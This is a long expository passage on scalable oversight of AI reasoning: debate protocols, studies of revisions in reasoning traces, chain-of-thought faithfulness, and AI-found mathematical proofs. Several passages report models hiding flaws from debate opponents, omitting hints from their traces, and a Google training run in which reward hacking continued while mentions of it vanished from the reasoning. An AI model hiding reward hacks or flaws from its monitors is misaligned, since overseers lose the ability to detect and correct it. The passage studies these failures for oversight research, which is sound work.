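Part of the problem is that experts often know things for reasons other than the arguments they give to others. A physicist may see an answer quickly using concepts that took years to learn, then have to write a long argument for someone who lacks those concepts. The physicist can be sure of the answer and still be unable to spot a mistake in the long argument. The mutilated chessboard is an extreme case, because the color argument takes three lines while solver proofs run to millions of clauses. A debater who could use only such clauses would know that the board can't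 be covered with dominoes, but couldn't tell which clause in an opponent's proof was wrong.

### Making the prover find the error

The dishonest debater has an advantage because the opponent has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues turn this around in prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, never has to point to a mistake and only states probabilities:

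1. Alice answers a question with yes or no, and Bob says how likely "yes" is. A random draw from Bob's probability gives a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into a few smaller ones whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the smaller questions.
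4. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, which implies an answer to the question that Alice split. Comparing this answer with Bob's earlier probability determines the payment. On average, Alice gains if she named the direction in which Bob's two sets of probabilities disagree, and loses if she named the wrong one. Bob gets the opposite.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller questions, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher stakes.
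6. In the last round, a person's judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that one of them is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true, which implies that the main claim is false. Alice now has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong. If she picks a sub-claim and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Over 100 tries she can expect to gain 0.99 and lose 0.99, so on average she gains nothing by hiding the flaw from Bob.

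Under the main theorem, Bob can respond to any strategy of Alice's with one that takes not much more computing and limits her average reward to roughly what her correct answers alone would earn. The theorem also implies that Alice can secure a minimum reward whatever Bob does, if she is honest, knows the answers to the smaller questions and has a suitable argument. If training gets both of them to play as the theory assumes, Alice does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee the right result on any particular question. The bound on Bob's computing also grows about eightfold with each sub-claim added to a split, so in practice the splits have to be small.

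The first version of the proof, from June 2025, contained an error in the definition of a suitable argument. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error. This account follows the July 2026 version.

A suitable argument is stable, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is fixed in advance. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps that all have to hold, a single error overturns it, so ρ is 100.

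An honest Alice can therefore lose if her only argument is a long chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They leave open how often this happens and whether a judge can tell if the evidence is independent. In the discussion of their post, Beth Barnes called the technical work impressive but didn't think it should change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and the stability condition excludes proofs in which every step has to be right. She also acknowledged that her recipe may not work for every claim, and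 that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

Irving agreed with Barnes. In reply to another reader, he added that the method assumes Alice and Bob are about equally capable. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to hide a flaw that she can find but Bob can't.

### How many steps someone has to check

Some of the same researchers have since shown that the problem with long chains is not limited to this protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler game. Alice splits a claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks one part at random, and they repeat the process with that part until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge.

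For example, Alice might say that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking one of them, even if he can't tell good papers from bad. But if she says only 50 of the 99 support it, one bad paper is enough to overturn the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules count this as a loss for Alice.

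With three such splits in a row and a ρ of 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each game, so about 190 games give him a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments. Unlike the earlier result, this one holds for each question separately, and each player does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than this one if people can only be asked to judge one claim at a time, and nothing is known about how they reach their answers. If a single flaw would ruin a 100-step argument, someone has to judge at least 90 of the steps to decide with 95% reliability whether the argument is sound, however the steps are chosen.

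Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest dealing with the limit by leaving the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof checker, which can check every step, and using debate for less exact evidence.

### Tests with AI models

Experiments with AI models haven't yet tested whether these ideas can expose a well-hidden flaw. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to settle. Guan and Hou see a gap between what the theory rewards and what models can learn from those rewards. They also list other likely causes, including the size of the models, which had between one and eight billion parameters. Their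 result shows that it is hard to teach small models the game, but because they used shallow trees and didn't measure obfuscation, it doesn't show whether the game exposes dishonest provers.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports better results from a more favourable setup. One model proposed a solution to a problem in coding, logic or mathematics, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Judges did better with the critic than with the proposer alone in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, mostly because they rejected more wrong solutions. On logic puzzles with Google's Gemini models, for example, the judge's score rose from 0.77 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Further rounds of argument improved results little.

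The judges seem to have mostly relied on the critic. With one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap may arise because questions that mislead a critic are also harder for a judge. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, so neither had an incentive to defend a solution it had identified as wrong. The judges saw the whole solution rather than one step, so the study is a better test of a second opinion than of checking individual steps.

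### Sound steps after a wrong description

None of these experiments tested whether judges would notice a bad reframing, so any conclusion about that is an inference. After a bad reframing, someone may reason correctly from the new description of the problem but answer a different question.

For example, suppose someone removes the two black squares next to a white corner of the chessboard, and two white squares elsewhere. A solver who knows the color argument may reason that 30 white and 30 black squares are left, that each domino covers one of each, and that 30 dominoes will therefore cover the board. The first two steps are right, but the conclusion is wrong, because the corner has no neighbor left and so no domino can cover it. Counting colors can rule out a covering but can't show that one exists, because it ignores where the squares are.

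Like the mistake about the banned film, this one is an omission. Judges who saw only the counts would approve them. A judge who saw the step from "the colors balance" to "dominoes can cover the board" might approve that too, especially after learning how well the colors worked on the original puzzle. Under Ought's rules, a rebuttal could only have quoted the solver's own correct statements.

A critic who can object freely needs only one sentence about the corner. A bad reframing may be easier to point out than the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because it usually sits in a single step. It is unclear whether the judge will then decide correctly, and the theory doesn't help because it takes human judgment as given. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify whether the parts of a split settle the original question, so their protocol may reject a valid split that is hard to verify.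 The overlapping pens in the animals puzzle could lose for that reason.

A reader of the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if people's judgments are systematically biased. Irving replied that this can make the scheme unsafe even if the debate works perfectly, and that some protocols may withstand some kinds of bias.

In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano spared the debaters much of this difficulty. To avoid arguments about wording, they appointed a "question-definer", who told the debaters what a problem meant without seeing the debate. This is reasonable for a textbook problem, where the wording and similar problems show what the author had in mind. For an unsolved problem, there may be no one who knows which details matter.

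People could divide up the work of trying both descriptions on small cases to see whether they agree. On a 4 by 4 board with the same kind of gap, the colors balance, but anyone who tries to place the dominoes will soon notice the stranded corner. The test works only if someone includes such a case. If the testers removed just one white square and one black one each time, the two descriptions would always agree, because dominoes can cover every such board, as the mathematician Ralph Gomory proved.

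## Changes of approach in the written reasoning of AI models

In Ought's study and in the debates, someone wrote an argument for a judge to read. Many AI models also write while they are still working on a problem, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. It can contain false starts, checks and abandoned ideas, so a supervisor who reads it may be able to see where the model changes its approach to the problem.

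A model writes its trace one word or word fragment at a time, and everything it has written so far influences what comes next. Later steps can therefore use intermediate results in the trace. But the trace doesn't record the billions of calculations the model carries out for each word, so a change of representation could happen during them without appearing in the text.

### Rewarding steps or answers

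Process supervision rewards a model for each good step in its reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Of developers' training methods, process supervision comes closest to the oversight Ought argued for, and it has worked well in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of single steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one model to predict these judgments and another to predict whether the final answer was right. Each model then picked the most promising of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on answers.

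Judging steps one at a time has the same weakness as other local checks. In the animals puzzle, a rater would give full marks to arithmetic that can't lead to a solution, but would find it much harder to rate "perhaps the pens can overlap" before anyone had followed it up.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. It had trained the model by rewarding correct final answers in a fixed format, with no rewards for individual steps. As training went on, the model's traces grew longer and began to include passages in which it reconsidered its work. In the best-known example, the model was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "wait", called this an "aha moment", and started the problem again. DeepSeek took this as a sign that a model can learn to rethink a problem without anyone teaching it how. Within weeks,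 Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that base models, which hadn't had this training, already wrote similar phrases.

### A million traces

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such passages help. They trained three small open-weight models with a method like DeepSeek's and collected more than a million traces. They saved copies of each model during training and had every copy attempt the same problems eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.

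The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, worked on mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way on a crowded grid. Cryptic crossword clues are misleading on purpose. In "Shoe liner at home on fish", "at home" stands for IN and "fish" for SOLE, which gives INSOLE, a shoe liner.

GPT-4o read the traces and looked for shifts. To count, a trace had to contain a phrase such as "wait" or "that's wrong", followed by a real revision, such as a new method or a different answer. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reserved the term "aha moment" for something stricter, which applies to a particular problem at a particular stage of training:

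1. At all earlier stages, the model almost always failed on the problem.
2. At all earlier stages, its traces for the problem rarely contained a shift.
3. At this stage, traces with a shift are right more often than its traces for the problem overall.

Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces, but only 1.79% of the samples met the strict definition. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the third condition accepts any improvement, however small. With only eight attempts per problem at each setting, a single lucky trace could meet it.

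| Model | Problems | Traces with a shift | Correct with a shift | Correct without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

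Across all three kinds of problem, the smallest model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without. This comparison makes shifts look worse than they are, because about 83% of them came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. In mathematics the gap is 18 percentage points, partly because harder problems produce more shifts. Comparing traces for the same problem and adjusting for temperature reduces the gap to about eight points.

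A model has little reason to change a first approach that is going well, so shifts are more likely in attempts that are already going badly. People, too, are often stuck before they reframe a problem. The remaining gap therefore does not mean that changing approach does harm.

Crosswords are the exception, and the task most like an insight problem. Traces with a shift were right about twice as often as traces without one, but after the same adjustments the advantage shrank to three points and was no longer statistically significant. At the highest temperature, shifts were associated with lower accuracy. The experiment included only about 1,000 shifts on 130 clues, too few to establish whether shifts help on problems of this kind.

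D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on the mathematics problems. GPT-4o was right in 34% of traces with a shift and 66% of those without. The paper's text puts DeepSeek-R1's shift rate at no more than 0.25% at any temperature, but a table puts it at 4.96%. Because these rates conflict, the study is weak evidence about DeepSeek-R1, the model that started the discussion.

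### Whether a reader would notice

Some of the shifts in this study change the method without reframing the problem. In one example, a model starts to solve x² − 5x − 14 = 0 by completing the square, which proves awkward, and then factors the expression instead. The equation, the permitted steps and the goal all stay the same. Another example is closer to a reframing. Asked how many pairs of non-negative whole numbers add up to 20, a model first treats the question as one about permutations. It then treats it as one about placing a divider in a row of 20 identical objects. There are 21 places for the divider, so there are 21 pairs.

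People also had trouble agreeing on whether a trace contained a shift. When six volunteers judged 20 traces, two volunteers gave the same answer 70% of the time on average, compared with about half the time if they had guessed. GPT-4o's answer matched the majority's on 18 of the 20 traces.

In one of these traces, the model is asked how many values a can have if a and b are whole numbers, a is smaller than b, their greatest common divisor is 210 and their least common multiple is 210³. The model overlooks that 7 divides 210, concludes that a and b are both 210, notices that a should be smaller, and begins again by comparing powers of 2, 3 and 5. It answers that there are infinitely many values, but there are eight. GPT-4o counted this as a shift, which is defensible because the model did notice a contradiction and try something else, but a supervisor would have been wrong to take the new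 start as a sign of progress.

The detector also needs words such as "wait", so it misses changes that the model doesn't announce. Volunteers who read 100 traces without such words found no shifts, which suggests that unannounced changes are rare in the text. Neither the detector nor the volunteers could find changes in the model's internal calculations. The prompts may have produced some of the phrases, because the crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed.

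### Asking for a second look

A supervisor can also tell the model to reconsider. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the smallest model attempt every problem again with an added sentence saying it needed to reconsider and think step by step. In mathematics, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. On the second attempt, it corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and made about 23,500 right answers wrong. On crosswords, it corrected 5,380 and made 5,004 right answers wrong, so the gain was less than half a percentage point.

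The gains were larger where the model had been most uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over the possible next words. A supervisor could use this measure to decide when to make the request, whereas people's warmth ratings rarely gave a useful signal on insight problems. But on crosswords, where a new reading of the clue matters most, the request had almost no effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model used its second chance to find another approach or made fewer mistakes in the old one.

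These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026. Training raised the smallest one's accuracy on mathematics only from 31% to 35%, and on Rush Hour from zero to 0.01%. Larger models might change approach more often or more successfully.

### Better interpretations, found and dropped

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested eleven recent models on 300 Chinese and 100 English rebus puzzles, in which a picture stands for a word or phrase. In one, the letters M and A appear inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first read this as something like "man-in-the-moon". Then it wrote that it should sound the letters out carefully, and got "M-A-in-E", or Maine. Later in the trace, it wrote "let us reconsider" but gave the same answer for the same reason. Guo and colleagues counted only the earlier passage as a real revision.

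Guo and colleagues scored each interpretation on whether the answer was right, how many of the necessary clues the model had used, and how well the answer fitted those clues. In the example, the score rose from one third to the maximum of one. They could then check whether the model found a better interpretation than its current one, and whether it went on to use it.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Average length of trace, in characters | Better interpretations found | Share of these later dropped |
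|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 57.2% | 1,311 | 229 | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.2% | 19,205 | 593 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.8% | 1,492 | 172 | 14.0% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 41.2% | 13,898 | 1,084 | 60.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 36.2% | 3,847 | 486 | 38.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.2% | 2,729 | 262 | 42.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.5% | 310 | 238 | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 154 | 39 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.5% | 105 | 37 | 10.8% |
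| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.5% | 2,737 | 362 | 21.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 14.2% | 1,966 | 346 | 24.0% |

All eleven models sometimes found a better interpretation and then dropped it. A better interpretation doesn't have to include the right answer, because using one more clue also raises the score. Longer traces give a model more chances to both find and drop better interpretations. Even so, Doubao dropped 653 of the 1,084 it found. A supervisor who could recognize them could have helped.

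The models also often failed to fix a problem after identifying it. Qwen 3.7 Plus identified a conflict between its answer and the clues in 78% of its traces, but fewer than half of those contained an effective revision afterwards. Across the eleven models, the share of such traces with no later effective revision ranged from 33% to 67%.

Some of the traces are too short to show much reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 105 characters per puzzle, about one sentence, which leaves little room to try an idea and reject it. The researchers ran both GPT models and Claude Opus 4.8 with their built-in reasoning switched off and prompted them to write out their reasoning instead. The text may therefore differ from what these models write when they reason at length, and their scores probably understate what they can do.

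Part of the difficulty also came from seeing the pictures. In a follow-up with 100 puzzles, adding a written description of the picture raised the accuracy of three models by 10 to 16 percentage points. Also naming the kind of trick involved, such as counting objects or combining the sounds of words, changed the results by +5, +1 and −2 points, which is small enough to be chance. The name of the trick left most of the puzzle still to be solved, as does a hint to draw outside the dots in the nine-dot problem.

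Guo and colleagues checked their method against 62 effective revisions that people had confirmed in 110 reasoning traces. A search for reflective phrases alone, such as "wait", flagged 85 passages, of which 48 were real revisions. The full scoring method flagged 60, of which 49 were real. So a supervisor who stops at every reflective phrase will find most revisions, along with many false alarms. But the full method relies on a list of the clues that the right answer needs, which nobody has for an unsolved problem. Without the part of the score that uses this list, the method did no better than the phrase search.

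### Starting again without the earlier reasoning

If everything a model has written influences what it writes next, an early mistake may be hard to correct. Guo and colleagues tested this with Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max. They stopped each trace where the model had a preferred answer and first wrote that something didn't fit. From there, the model continued in two ways, one with all its earlier reasoning and the other with only the picture, the task and a short summary of the evidence and the conflict.

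| | With earlier reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus kept a wrong answer | 34 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected a wrong answer | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus lost a right answer | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max kept a wrong answer | 21 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max corrected a wrong answer | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max lost a right answer | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 |

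This is some of the best evidence in favor of workers who see little of the whole. The context they lack can include the reading of the problem that has failed so far, and a worker who has never seen that reading has no attachment to it and can start from the clues. The relay programmers, by contrast, kept inheriting the same faulty line. Missing context can therefore help, though critics of factored cognition treat it mainly as a handicap because a worker may lack something that matters.

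A reframing has to replace a wrong answer with a better one, but the models mostly replaced it with another wrong one, and the increase in corrections was not statistically significant. Across the two models, a fresh start corrected an extra 7 of 104 wrong answers but lost an extra 8 of 53 right ones. If those rates held generally, a fresh start would help only when at least about 70% of the doubtful answers were wrong. The counts are too small to rely on that figure, but the trade-off is probably real.

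The fresh worker also depended on the summary. The researchers had prepared it in a standard form, with help from another AI model, and it set out which evidence mattered and what didn't fit. A poor summary could have passed the old reading on to the worker.

Another test resembles Christiano's proposal to search and then evaluate. The researchers let each model make three independent attempts from the same point, then asked a new copy of the model to choose among the answers. With its earlier reasoning in context, Qwen 3.7 Plus produced the right answer at least once for 8 of the 60 puzzles, and the new copy chose it for 7 of those. Without that reasoning, the model produced the right answer for twice as many puzzles, 16, but the new copy chose it for only 10. Qwen 3.8 Max produced the right answer for 9 of its 44 puzzles both with and without its earlier reasoning, and the new copy chose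 it every time.

### Right answers that the model writes down and rejects

In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem using 201 Japanese children's riddles. A well-known riddle of this type asks which *pan* (bread) can't be eaten, and the answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. The solver has to shift attention from the meaning of *pan* to its sound.

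The researchers gave 120 of the riddles to 126 people, who answered 20 each and got 52.9% right on average. Of the 38 models they tested, those trained to reason at length averaged 17.6% on the same 120 riddles, and the others averaged 7.6%. GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored within the margin of error of the human average. Later models are stronger, so the low averages apply to models up to 2025 and are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

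For four models, Mizumoto and colleagues searched the traces behind wrong answers for the right one.

| Model | Wrong answers | Right answer appears in the trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 122 | 48 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 48 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140 | 35 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 172 | 9 | 5% |

They call these cases verification failures because the model came up with the right answer but didn't settle on it. A few of the students in the experiments by Schooler and colleagues had done the same when they wrote about their approach. The count of these cases is approximate. A computer searched for the exact words, so it missed right answers in another form, as Mizumoto and colleagues point out. The count could also be too high, because many answers are everyday words that might appear in a trace for some other reason.

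These cases matter for supervision because the reframing is already in the text, and someone only has to recognize it. For a riddle this is usually easy, since a pun that works is obvious once a person looks at it. A second reader could go through the rejected ideas without knowing how the model came up with them, and the list could easily be split among several readers. With larger problems, readers would need a way to tell which rejected idea deserved another try.

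### Whether writing gets in the way

If putting thoughts into words can interfere with insight in people, written reasoning might do the same to models. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues tested this on tasks where deliberation makes people perform worse, such as recognizing faces. In one task, models were given strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned before answering, scored 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. Written reasoning also lowered performance on two other tasks, but not on three more where deliberation hinders people.

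The tasks on which written reasoning hurt performance involve picking up patterns that are hard to describe, and none is an insight problem in the usual sense. Later results suggest that written reasoning helps with riddles. On all 201 riddles in the Japanese study, the odds of a right answer were 2.3 times as high for models trained to reason as for the others. The two groups also differ in age and training, so the writing may not be the cause. In a smaller test, however, the researchers showed four models some solved riddles with the reasoning written out, and all four then did better, two of them significantly. So far, there is no sign that written reasoning prevents models from solving wordplay.

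### What a trace leaves out

All these studies assume that the text is at least an accurate record of what the model tried. It may still leave out what led to the answer, as most of Maier's solvers did when they didn't mention the swinging cord. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested for this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

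A trace can also contain steps that have little effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues cite 2025 research that found this for some passages that looked like checks or corrections, so they treat the traces in their own study as behavior and make no claim about what happened inside the models. Mizumoto and colleagues see verification failures as evidence that traces aren't only justifications written after the fact, because a justification for a wrong answer wouldn't need to mention the right one. Their argument is reasonable for those traces, but it doesn't show that the traces are complete.

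METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reached a more hopeful result in August 2025. When a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the trace nearly always showed that the model had used it. If this holds for reframing, the long calculations that follow a new idea should appear in the trace more reliably than the idea itself, because a model can realize that a plus sign can change, or notice that *pan* is part of a longer word, without writing anything down.

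Training can make a trace even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a program might recognize the test cases and return the expected results. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such hacks became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

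This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. In a similar Google run where the thoughts were no longer visible, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. OpenAI had published a similar finding in March 2025. When it penalized a model for writing about its intention to cheat, the model kept cheating without writing about it.

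The same pressure could affect records of insight. A supervisor who marks down abandoned attempts, or rewards traces in which every step leads smoothly to the next, may train a model to stop writing about its failures. A reader would need to compare those failures to find out what all the attempts had in common. Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who was equally careful about rewards could read the steps but not train on them, and so couldn't use process supervision.

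## Machine-found proofs: every step checked, the idea not yet understood

A reader can find a good idea in a model's reasoning trace only by recognizing it, which is hard on a problem nobody has solved. But in mathematics, a proof checker can accept or reject a finished proof that no person understands. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an unreleased model had produced new results covering 372 open problems in 722 papers. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous problems in theoretical computer science. OpenAI also supplied a version of this proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

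### The conjecture

A unique game is a set of variables with constraints between pairs of them. In each constraint, the value of one variable leaves only one allowed value for the other. Suppose the values are the digits 0 to 9, and counting past 9 starts again at 0. Three constraints might be B = A + 3, C = B + 4 and A = C + 3. All three can hold, because going around the loop adds 10, which returns A to its starting value. If the last constraint is A = C + 2 instead, the loop adds 9, so at least one constraint has to fail.

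When all the constraints can hold together, finding a solution is easy. We can pick a value for one variable, use the constraints to work out the others, and start again with a different value if this leads to a contradiction. With ten values and a connected set of variables, that takes at most ten tries. The method stops working if even 1% of the constraints have to fail, because nobody knows which ones. If the bad constraints are scattered at random, a chain of 100 constraints contains at least one of them about 63% of the time.

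In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that no clever method can get around this. Suppose that in some games a suitable choice of values satisfies at least 99% of the constraints, and that in others no choice satisfies more than 1%. He conjectured that telling these two kinds of games apart is NP-hard once there are enough possible values. A fast method for doing so would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most experts believe have none. He conjectured the same for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

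The conjecture matters because it sets limits on approximation. The Max-Cut problem is to divide a network's members into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher share is NP-hard. OpenAI also released a separate proof of this limit that doesn't use the conjecture.

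### A new kind of code

The proof gives a fast procedure for turning any SAT problem of a standard type into a unique game, according to the theorem as stated in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website. If the SAT problem has a solution, some choice of values satisfies nearly all the constraints in the game. If it has none, every choice fails nearly all of them. Producing this gap is the hard part, because a SAT problem without a solution may come very close to having one.

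To create the gap, researchers use codes that spread each value over a long table. A test compares the entries at two positions that differ by random noise. A table that properly encodes a value should nearly always pass, and any other table should usually fail.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages about the proof from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz. She had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and called the construction recursive and alien. She still thought there might be a proof that uses a more natural code.

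Part of the idea is easier to explain than her description suggests. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, used AI models to read 38 of the 372 groups of papers and pick out their new devices. In this proof, a decoder turns a long string of bits into a short value, and the noise has to meet two conditions:

- Adding the noise to the long string rarely changes the decoded value.
- Any rich enough set of parities notices the noise at least one time in eight. A parity records whether a fixed group of bits contains an odd number of ones, and it notices the noise if the answer changes.

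A decoder made only of parities can't meet both requirements. Its parities would form a rich enough set that the noise would change its output at least one time in eight, which is too often. The decoder in the proof therefore also multiplies bits together. The model designed it by nesting many copies of a small block that multiplies its inputs in pairs.

According to Xie, three researchers tried to reach the same goal in 2018 with a more complicated test but couldn't fit it into the rest of a proof. The new proof keeps the simple test and changes the noise. This looks like a reframing, since it changes what a solver treats as fixed. It can be stated in one sentence, but that sentence is still far from a proof, as we would expect from the nine-dot experiments.

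Most of the proofs in Xie's sample rely at least partly on known methods, often in a field where Xie found no earlier use of them. OpenAI described an earlier case in which a model used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove a conjecture in geometry. A group of geometers might never have thought to consult a number theorist. A model that has learned both subjects still has to make the connection, but it doesn't need to consult another specialist.

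### One agent or many

Most of the release seems to come from solvers working alone, so it is probably not good evidence about dividing work. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent, given a single prompt, produced almost all the results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 and concludes that this rules out teams of 10,000 agents. It also reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly one in eleven.

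OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how the model found the Unique Games proof. The best clue is one of the ten reasoning summaries OpenAI released. The prompt was about a different question, whether a standard approximation method is the best possible for a broad class of problems. Researchers had known since 2008 that the Unique Games Conjecture, if true, would settle this. According to Xie, the summary records that the conjecture came up as a subgoal.

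So the model broke its task into parts, but nobody gave those parts to workers who saw nothing else. If a single agent did the work, it could use what it learned on one part in the next, and change the parts when they didn't work. Such an agent is closer to Harth's lone thinker, who alternates between asking and answering, than to a tree of workers with ten minutes each.

Another summary gives a glimpse of how a new idea can arise. It belongs to a proof of Erdős's conjecture that any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. The usual argument loses precision in each of many rounds, and the losses compound. In Xie's account, the new proof's central idea appears in the summary as a fix for this problem. The model arranged the quantities in levels so that the loss at each level depends only on the levels above it. Similarly,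 people in Kaplan and Simon's chessboard study made progress by noticing what their failures had in common. But the summaries are compressed and may leave out whatever prompted the idea.

A November 2026 proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is better evidence for divided work. The conjecture is about how much quantum computers can gain on problems without special structure. Turturean (2026, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*) chose the problem and built a system around an unreleased Anthropic model. Instances of the model searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised other instances' work and communication. Lean has checked the result.

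Dividing the work among machines can therefore lead to a proof of a hard open problem. But these instances had different roles and exchanged ideas, so they were more like the engineer's design team than the workers in factored cognition. Nobody has reported a comparison with a single instance given the same computing budget, so finding the proof might not have required a team. It is also unclear whether the proof required a reframing.

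### What Lean checks

The Lean version of the Unique Games proof has 475 files. They include new formal proofs of several older theorems that the argument depends on. One of these is a version of the PCP theorem, a central result about proofs that someone can test by reading only a few places in them. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust earlier papers that only people have checked.

This kind of work used to take specialist teams years. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents under human supervision wrote a 126,367-line Lean proof of an important theorem in quantum complexity in 63 days. The agents and their supervisors also corrected side conditions and error bounds in the published proof, which suggests that strict local checks catch mistakes that expert readers miss.

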